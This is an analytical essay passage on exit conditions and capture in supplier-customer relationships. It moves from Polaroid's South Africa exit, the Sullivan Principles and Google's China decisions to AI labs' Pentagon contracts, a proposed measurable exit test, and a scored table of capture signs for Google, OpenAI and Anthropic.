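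Polaroid assessed the trial itself and decided on 30 December 1971 to continue. Average pay for the distributor's Black staff had risen 22%, to about $127 a month. But the Southern Africa Committee (1972), an American anti-apartheid group, pointed out that the president of Johannesburg's Chamber of Commerce thought a family needed $140 to live decently. Two researchers at the South African Institute of Race Relations judged the experiment a failure if its aim was to improve conditions for Black South Africans in general. Polaroid conceded that it had had little visible effect on other companies. The company had never said how large a rise, or how many imitators, would count as success, so it could call almost any result encouraging.

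The ban on government sales was much clearer, but Polaroid did not check compliance with it well enough. In 1971 its vice-president told Congress that the government might still obtain film indirectly. Early in 1972 the Southern Africa Committee's newsletter reported that Frank & Hirsch would not consider hiring people under government banning orders, for fear of losing government contracts. Those contracts may have been for other companies' products, but Polaroid had good reason to investigate them.

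In 1975 Indrus Naidoo, an employee of Polaroid's distributor Frank & Hirsch, arranged for a copy of a delivery note to reach the United States. The note was for film sent to the bureau that administered the passbooks. Frank & Hirsch had been billing through a Johannesburg drugstore and delivering the film in unmarked cartons, according to Southern Africa (1978), an anti-apartheid magazine. The Boston Globe covered the story in November 1977, and Polaroid's investigators confirmed it. On 21 November Polaroid cut its business ties with South Africa, becoming the first major American firm to leave for political reasons (GBH's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*).

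The experiment's vague goals had led to a renewal, while the clear ban led Polaroid to leave soon after it had proof of a breach. That proof took more than six years to emerge and came from an employee of the distributor. Leaving also cost little, since sales were still below $5 million a year. Even then, Polaroid did not tell its distributors in other countries to stop supplying South Africa.

### What the Sullivan Principles measured

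Polaroid's experiment inspired a much larger scheme, according to *The World Is Watching* (2006). Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, had joined the board of General Motors in 1971 and at first wanted the company to leave South Africa. In March 1977 he published a code of conduct for American employers there. The code called for desegregated workplaces, equal pay for equal work, training for Black employees and help with their lives outside work.

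Twelve companies signed at the start, including General Motors, Ford and IBM. By 1985, 112 of about 250 American companies in South Africa had signed, according to Seidman's *Monitoring Multinationals* (2003). They signed largely because universities and pension funds, under pressure from anti-apartheid campaigners, had begun to sell shares in companies that did not comply.

The consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded each signatory. The companies it graded paid for the work, about $18,000 a month in total, which was also a weakness of pollution auditing in Gujarat. The firm relied mostly on what the companies reported about themselves and never asked their employees about unions. Some companies tied local managers' bonuses to the grade. The managers learned that spending on schools and ambulances raised the grade, and Seidman found that they spent with little regard for whether the money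 helped.

The share of supervisors who were not white rose from 3% to 16% between 1977 and 1993. Some of that rise might have happened without the code, and Seidman found no evidence that the gap between Black and white average wages narrowed. *Private Pressure for Social Change in South Africa* (Bernasek and Porter, 1997) examined hiring, wages and promotion at a sample of signatories and called the effect "modest at best". Companies made even less progress on unions. Three years after a government commission reported on Black unions in 1979, only nine American companies had signed formal agreements recognizing such unions, but many more had top grades (*Beyond Desegregation* (2020)).

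Critics called the principles camouflage that protected companies from pressure to leave, and there is some evidence for this. When Multinational Monitor surveyed large companies in 1985, most of those in South Africa quickly mentioned their high ratings. Reid Weedon ran the grading, and his firm earned its fees from companies that stayed. He told The Harvard Crimson (1985) that investors who sold their shares would have "no leverage to do anything".

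Complying did place some burden on the companies. The scheme dropped 30 of its 146 signatories in 1983, and some companies that refused to pay the fee called it "low-grade blackmail", according to the Heritage Foundation's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*. Whether the code delayed withdrawals depends on what its signatories would have done without it. Some might have left sooner under investor pressure, while others would have stayed and changed nothing.

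The more basic problem was that the grades mainly measured what a company did for its workers and Black communities. The campaigners objected to the taxes it paid and its sales to the state, which the code did not restrict. A company could earn the top grade every year while the government became more repressive, so the grades could not show when it was time to leave.

### Sullivan's deadline

In May 1985, Sullivan added a test of the government's conduct. He would call on all American companies to leave South Africa if it had not abolished apartheid within two years. On 3 June 1987, three days after the deadline, he asked them to withdraw within nine months and urged the United States to impose an embargo. He said that the companies had made progress but that "the main pillars of apartheid still remain".

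A council of 104 chief executives from signatory companies rejected the call. One of its leaders, Allan Murray of Mobil, said they would now have to carry out the Sullivan Principles "without Sullivan" (Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*). More than 100 American companies had sold their South African subsidiaries in the previous 18 months, but Seidman attributes the departures mainly to recession, unrest, sanctions and the "hassle factor" of staying.

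Sullivan kept his word, but the deadline bound only him. He might have achieved more by giving passing grades only to companies that promised in writing to leave if the test failed. Investors already used the grades to choose shares, so they could have sold their shares in any company that broke its promise. Many companies would probably have refused to sign, and investors would then have learned in 1985 how those companies planned to respond.

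### Google's exit from China and attempted return

Google opened a censored Chinese search site, Google.cn, in January 2006. It needed the Chinese state's permission to operate, though the state was not its customer. Google promised to tell users when it had removed results, to keep offering its uncensored site, and to keep services that held personal data, such as Gmail, out of China. The next month it told Congress that it would watch for new laws and restrictions, and would "not hesitate to reconsider our approach to China" if it could not meet its aims.

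Outsiders could check most of those promises, but the promises covered Google's own conduct. Google did not specify what the Chinese government would have to do to make it leave, and promised only to reconsider. It then stayed through four years of censorship, which tightened markedly in 2009.

On 12 January 2010 Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, even if that meant closing the site. Hackers in China had attacked it and more than twenty other American companies, and outsiders had been routinely reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) also cited growing limits on online speech. Those limits alone had not made Google act, so the attack was probably decisive.

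In *Google's new approach to China*, Drummond (2010), then Google's chief legal officer, wrote that executives in the United States had made the decision without the knowledge of employees in China. This may have been meant to protect those employees from the authorities. It also meant that the people whose jobs depended on Google staying in China had no part in the decision.

In March Google began sending Chinese users to its uncensored Hong Kong site. When officials threatened not to renew its licence, it replaced the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site (Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010)). Google had stopped censoring, but it still wanted to keep doing business in China.

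In 2017 Google began work on Dragonfly, a censored search app for the Chinese market. The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018 and later reported that a prototype linked searches to users' phone numbers. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness about such work. Chief executive Sundar Pichai defended exploring the idea, saying Google could answer well over 99% of queries. Google told the Senate in July 2019 that it had ended the project.

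Chinese censorship had become stricter since Google left in 2010, so its original objections still applied when it planned to return. Google had explained why it left but had never said what would have to change before it came back. A supplier that leaves without setting conditions for its return can face the same case-by-case decision again, with new managers and a stronger incentive to return because the market has grown.

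### What the AI labs have published

None of the four frontier labs that sell to the Pentagon appears to have published an exit condition for a government customer. OpenAI comes closest: it says it can terminate over a breach and warns that lasting "misalignment" may end a partnership. Both statements leave OpenAI free to stay, and it has not said who would decide or by when. Google and xAI have no publicly known equivalent.

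Anthropic's two red lines worked somewhat like an exit condition in February 2026, because the company had set them before the Pentagon asked it to drop them. They were easy to apply because the Pentagon had put its demand in writing. If the Pentagon had accepted the red lines and then quietly ignored them, Anthropic would have had no published test to apply and little chance of noticing. Microsoft likewise partly cut off the Israeli defence ministry after a newspaper investigation rather than a scheduled review.

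The labs' safety frameworks already include rules of this kind for dangerous capabilities, and the labs could write similar rules about a customer's conduct.

### A condition that a lab could measure

A lab with a classified contract could publish terms like these:

- The customer fails the test if reviewers confirm a use on a published list of forbidden uses and the customer does not stop it within 30 days. It also fails if it withholds the records for 30 days, or requires the lab to remove a filter that enforces the list.
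- Reviewers with security clearances, whom neither the lab nor the customer chooses or pays, apply the test every six months and publish only whether the customer passed.
- After two failures in a row, the lab supplies no new models and ends the contract following a 180-day handover.
- The lab puts $50 million in the hands of a third party, who gives it away if the lab stays regardless.
- The lab returns only after the customer has passed two reviews under the same test.

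Counting missing records as a failure matters most when the work is secret, because otherwise the customer could pass by hiding what it does, as Polaroid's distributor did for years.

Requiring two failed reviews in a row before the lab leaves protects both sides from mistakes. If reviewers wrongly fail a compliant customer 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance of at least one wrong failure in ten reviews over five years. The chance of two in a row is only about 2%, if the errors are independent. The drawback is that a customer that is breaking the terms gets at least six more months. A lab might make an exception for the most serious uses and leave after a single confirmed case.

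The $50 million would outweigh a year's profit on a small contract, but it would not deter a lab that, like Anthropic, hopes to earn billions from the public sector within five years. Such a lab could add a cost that grows with the company, for example by letting employees who resign over an ignored failure keep their unvested shares.

A fixed rule will sometimes force a lab out when staying would do more good, perhaps because a less careful rival would take over. But a lab can make this argument at every breach, and if it makes an exception whenever the argument seems strong, it is back to deciding case by case. It could instead let its board overrule the test once, provided the lab publishes the reasons and forfeits the deposit.

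Since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a lab must also consider whether the exit condition itself would look like a supply chain risk. Short contracts that lapse unless the lab renews them would reduce this danger, because the lab would only have to decline new work rather than switch anything off. The handover also helps, and 180 days is demanding but realistic, judging by how quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude.

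A lab can adopt the dates, the deposit and the rule about returning on its own, but the reviewers need the Pentagon's permission to see classified records. A lab that asks for that permission before signing will at least learn whether the customer is willing to let anyone check.

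## Signs that accommodation is becoming capture

An exit condition tests how the customer behaves. Outsiders also need a way to test the lab, because a captured lab could keep its exit condition and interpret it however the customer preferred. Outsiders face a similar problem with regulators accused of serving the industries they oversee. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his Harvard colleague David Moss think people make that accusation too easily, and they have set out what it takes to prove it.

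### Carpenter's standard, adapted to a supplier

Generations of studies found that agencies' decisions matched what industry wanted, but few could show that capture was the reason, according to Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*. Sometimes the public and the industry simply want the same thing. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask an accuser to show three things:

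- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could prove the accuser wrong;
- that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- that the industry meant this to happen and did something that explains a good part of the change.

It isn't enough that the industry had a motive or that it benefited.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws that Congress has passed as the baseline. For a lab that supplies a powerful customer, the baseline can be the lab's own published commitment, which is dated and which the lab would find it hard to object to, having written it. The right version is the one in force before the customer made its demand, since otherwise a lab could pass the test by loosening its policy first. This baseline can show that a lab has departed from its commitment, but not whether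 doing so caused harm, because the original commitment may have been a bad one.

The Pentagon's intent is easier to show than that of most industries, because Hegseth's January 2026 memo put the demand for "any lawful use" in writing. It is harder to show that the demand caused a lab to loosen its terms, since the lab may have been responding to rivals that had already signed, or its leaders may always have wanted to arm democracies.

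A lab could meet all three parts of the standard and still have only accommodated its customer. Carpenter and Moss define capture as something that happens consistently or repeatedly, so one concession under pressure is not enough. For a supplier, the standard also needs evidence that the lab can no longer refuse its customer.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Regulation is weakly captured when it does less good than it should but is still better than none, and strongly captured when the public would be better off scrapping the rules or replacing the agency. By analogy, a lab is weakly captured if its remaining limits still restrain the customer more than the next supplier's would. In that case it makes more sense to repair the contract than to leave.

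### Eight signs and how to measure them

Few outsiders will have enough evidence to meet the full standard. The signs below are easier to observe, but each has at least one innocent explanation.

| Sign | How to measure it | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrictions only repeat the law | List lawful uses that the public commitment rules out, and count how many the contract forbids | The law already covers what worries the lab |
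| The customer's definitions replace ordinary ones | Have people judge sample cases by the ordinary meaning and by the contract's, and count the differences | Officials need one definition for all suppliers |
| Exemptions grow while the public policy stays the same | Count new exemptions each year and compare them with the dates of policy changes | The general rules blocked harmless work |
| The lab gives up rights to monitor or block use | Compare its rights with those it keeps over ordinary customers | Secret networks cannot send records outside |
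| Concessions run one way | List each side's requests in successive drafts and mark which the other side granted | The lab's first terms were unreasonable |
| Internal critics learn less and risk more | Record when staff hear of contracts, and compare critics' promotions and dismissals with those of similar colleagues | Security rules limit what staff may know, and some protesters break workplace rules |
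| Reasons appear after the decision | Find the earliest dated record of the stated reason | The negotiations were confidential |
| The lab can name no request it refused | Ask for one dated refusal that someone else can confirm | The customer never asked for anything objectionable |

Suppose a lab's public policy rules out ten lawful uses and its contract forbids two of them. The contract then keeps 20% of the restrictions the lab promised beyond what the law requires. If the next contract forbids only one, the share falls to 10%, and outsiders can see the decline even if they disagree about how serious each use is.

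Most of the signs show how far a lab has moved from its safety commitments or how little it can see of how customers use its models. Two signs deserve more weight because they are better evidence of whether the lab could still refuse a customer: only the lab makes concessions, and it has never turned down a request.

### How Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compare

The entries below use public evidence up to early December 2026. Google's entries start in 2018, when it pledged not to build weapons, and the other two labs' entries start in 2024.

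| Sign | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrictions only repeat the law | Present: the reported terms only discourage the two disputed uses | Present: the weapons clause follows law and policy, though the surveillance clause probably goes further | Absent: it banned two lawful uses |
| Customer's definitions | Unknown: the full contract is secret | Present: Pentagon policy decides when a weapon needs human control | Absent: it kept a say in how its bans applied |
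| Growing exemptions | Unknown: any exemptions are in unpublished contracts | Present: it worked with DARPA while still banning military use | Present: its government exceptions appear to have grown since 2024 |
| Rights given up | Present: it must reportedly adjust filters on request | Unknown: the contract's oversight section is redacted | Present: it could not see prompts on Pentagon systems |
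| One-way concessions | Present: no known Pentagon concession of substance | Absent: the Pentagon accepted the surveillance amendment | Absent: it dropped many limits, but the Pentagon long worked under two bans |
| Internal critics | Present: it dismissed protesters in 2024 and did not announce the 2026 deal to staff | Unknown: little is public about how critics fared | Unknown: fewer staff see full Risk Reports, but no penalties are known |
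| Reasons after the decision | Present: it confirmed the classified deal after the press had reported it | Present: its detailed principles came about five months after its classified deal | Absent: it explained its main policy changes when it made them |
| No refused request | Absent: it left a drone contest after an ethics review | Absent, by its own account: it rejected the clause on refusal rates | Absent: it refused to drop its two bans |

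Google shows five signs, OpenAI four and Anthropic two. If every unknown sign were present, the counts would be seven, six and three. Anthropic therefore shows the fewest signs whatever the secret documents contain, but OpenAI could show more than Google.

These counts are only a rough guide, because one clause can produce several signs, as Google's duty to adjust its filters does. Some entries are also close calls. Google gave an official excuse for leaving the drone contest, so a stricter judge might say it still has not publicly acknowledged refusing anything.

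Anthropic's two signs are a warning about the method, because a lab can evidently show both and still refuse its customer at great cost.

**Google.** Google has moved further from its original commitment than the other two, but the Pentagon may not have caused every step. Google dropped its 2018 pledge in February 2025, and no public record shows that the Pentagon asked it to. The classified deal of April 2026 fits Carpenter's standard better. The Pentagon made its demand in writing, and Google accepted it after proposing its own limits and after managers had assured Alex Turner that the company would not.

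After the deal, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed", according to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind*. If that is right, either the principles allowed the deal or Google made an exception to them, and nobody can tell which without reading the contract.

Google's treatment of critics is also hard to judge. Some DeepMind staff say they are afraid that speaking up will harm their careers (וולמן (2026), in *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה*, on the Israeli news site ynet). A director who left in June over the defence contracts said the decision had become "unavoidable" (Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). These fears and departures show that people are unhappy, but they are weaker evidence of how Google treats critics than the dismissals of 2024, because a worried employee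 may be wrong about what management would do. Promotion records would be better evidence.

Some evidence supports Google too. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Google told the BBC it reviews public-sector contracts against its usage policies and AI principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that this oversight was neither meaningful nor sufficient for military and classified work. The drone contest suggests that Google's reviewers have rejected or changed at least one contract, and Google could support its side by publishing the total.

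The evidence shows that Google accommodated the Pentagon heavily in April 2026. It doesn't show capture, because Google had turned down other military work two months earlier and its leaders may have wanted the deal anyway. A second large concession, on something Google had publicly promised to refuse, would make capture much more likely.

**OpenAI.** The case for OpenAI's independence relies heavily on the company's account of the clause about "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon supports that account, saying that the phrase appears in no current contract with OpenAI, but this leaves open whether an earlier contract contained it. The information request that produced the document was only for final contracts, and none of the released papers was labelled a draft, according to 凤凰网's *美国国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the original report.

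If OpenAI did accept the clause and later had it removed, it would have no refusal to cite. It has also given up a lot on weapons. But it would still have the surveillance amendment of March 2026, which the Pentagon accepted after OpenAI had signed the contract. A captured supplier would be unlikely to reopen a finished contract to add a restriction, even under pressure from its own staff and customers.

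Anthropic's largest retreat, dropping its promise to pause, was a real shift away from a stated commitment. But it fails the third part of Carpenter's standard, because the evidence points to competition between labs and not to the Pentagon. Williams and Freund add that the company promised a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguards if the cost was similar. The new policy also no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the text. This omission has no known link to a customer, but someone looking for capture should ask about edits like it.

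### A test outside the AI labs

These signs come from the disputes they are meant to explain, so they need to be tested on a different case. Microsoft's work for the Israeli defence ministry is a suitable one, because an observer could have applied the signs in July 2025, just before the press exposed Unit 8200's phone recordings.

That observer would have found few signs of capture. The ministry was buying on standard commercial terms, which banned mass surveillance of civilians whether or not it was legal. Microsoft was not known to have given the ministry any exemptions, and its promise not to read customers' files applied to all customers. Two signs were arguably present. Microsoft had dismissed employees who protested against the contract, and it said in May that it had denied some Israeli requests for emergency help but did not identify any of them.

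The observer should have predicted that Microsoft could still refuse its customer, and in September it did, by disabling some of the ministry's services. But the signs would not have revealed the larger problem, that Microsoft had failed to notice forbidden use on its own servers. A supplier can keep good terms and the right to enforce them but rarely check whether customers comply. Anyone applying the signs to a lab should therefore also ask how many reviews it carried out in the past year and what it found.

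A fair test also needs a case where capture really happened, and such cases are surprisingly hard to find. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business until Congress abolished it, probably comes closest to meeting their standard. In 1975 a Justice Department official, Donald Baker, told the Senate that regulators with broad discretion, including the Board, had generally used it in favour of the companies they regulated, which resembles one-way concessions. Yet even here, Carpenter and Moss think it is hard to prove that the airlines' own actions caused the shift in their favour. If the best-known case falls short, failing to prove that a lab is captured is only weak evidence that it is independent.

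### The risk of fitting signs to known cases

After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, commentators quickly concluded that the drilling regulator had been a "rubber stamp" for BP. The disaster made every earlier contact between officials and the industry look like a sign of capture. Carpenter and Moss cite Christopher Carrigan's later study of the agency as one of the studies suggesting that observers have often claimed capture on thin evidence.

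In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that it would increasingly take the railways' view of things. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only what a lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. The Pentagon's request for a model that rarely refuses is weak evidence of capture for the same reason, because it shows what the customer wanted but not whether the customer got it.

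With only three labs, a sign can easily seem to work by chance. Suppose we believe that Google and OpenAI have given way and Anthropic has not. A useless sign that is present or absent at random has a one in eight chance of matching that pattern. Someone who tried 20 useless signs would expect two or three to match and might publish only those. Chance alone would produce about one match among the eight signs here, and two match: restrictions that only repeat the law, and reasons that appear after the decision.

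The remedy is to settle on the signs and measures now and apply them to future decisions. OpenAI's original Pentagon agreement runs for two years from the summer of 2025, so the two sides will probably negotiate again by mid-2027. Before then, two people could independently score each lab for the signs, using documents with the company's name removed, and write down which labs they expect to concede most. If labs with few signs made concessions and labs with many did not, the signs would be useless for predicting concessions.

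### What secrecy hides and who could check

Most of what we know about Anthropic's negotiations comes from its lawsuits. OpenAI and Google have not sued, so their drafts remain private, and outsiders learn about them mainly from leaks and information requests. The comparison is therefore uneven, because new documents are more likely to change our view of Google, for better or worse, than our view of Anthropic.

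Different people could check different signs:

- **Contract terms, definitions and oversight rights.** Many of the contract papers that The Intercept obtained are heavily redacted. Members of Congress's armed services committees and the Pentagon's inspector general could ask for the full versions.
- **Exemptions and the timing of reasons.** A lab's board could compare each government contract with the public policy and see when executives first wrote down their reasons. It could publish the number of exemptions without describing any of them.
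- **One-way concessions and refused requests.** Someone would need to see successive drafts. An auditor with a security clearance could confirm that a refusal took place and give only its date and general subject.
- **Treatment of critics.** Unions and journalists can study this without a clearance, although staff on classified projects may be unable to explain what they objected to.

A customer can also get what it wants by having the lab train a more compliant model, without changing any of these documents. Vincent reported in September that the Pentagon had begun early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. A tuned model might refuse less because the lab gave in to the customer, or because the tuning corrected a flaw in the commercial version, which often misclassified ordinary military language as a threat.

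Cleared testers could tell these explanations apart by giving both versions the same requests, half of them legitimate military work and half uses that the lab has publicly promised to refuse. If the military version refuses less often only on the legitimate work, the lab has fixed a fault. If it also refuses less often on the prohibited uses, the lab has weakened a commitment. The testers could publish the refusal rates without revealing the requests.
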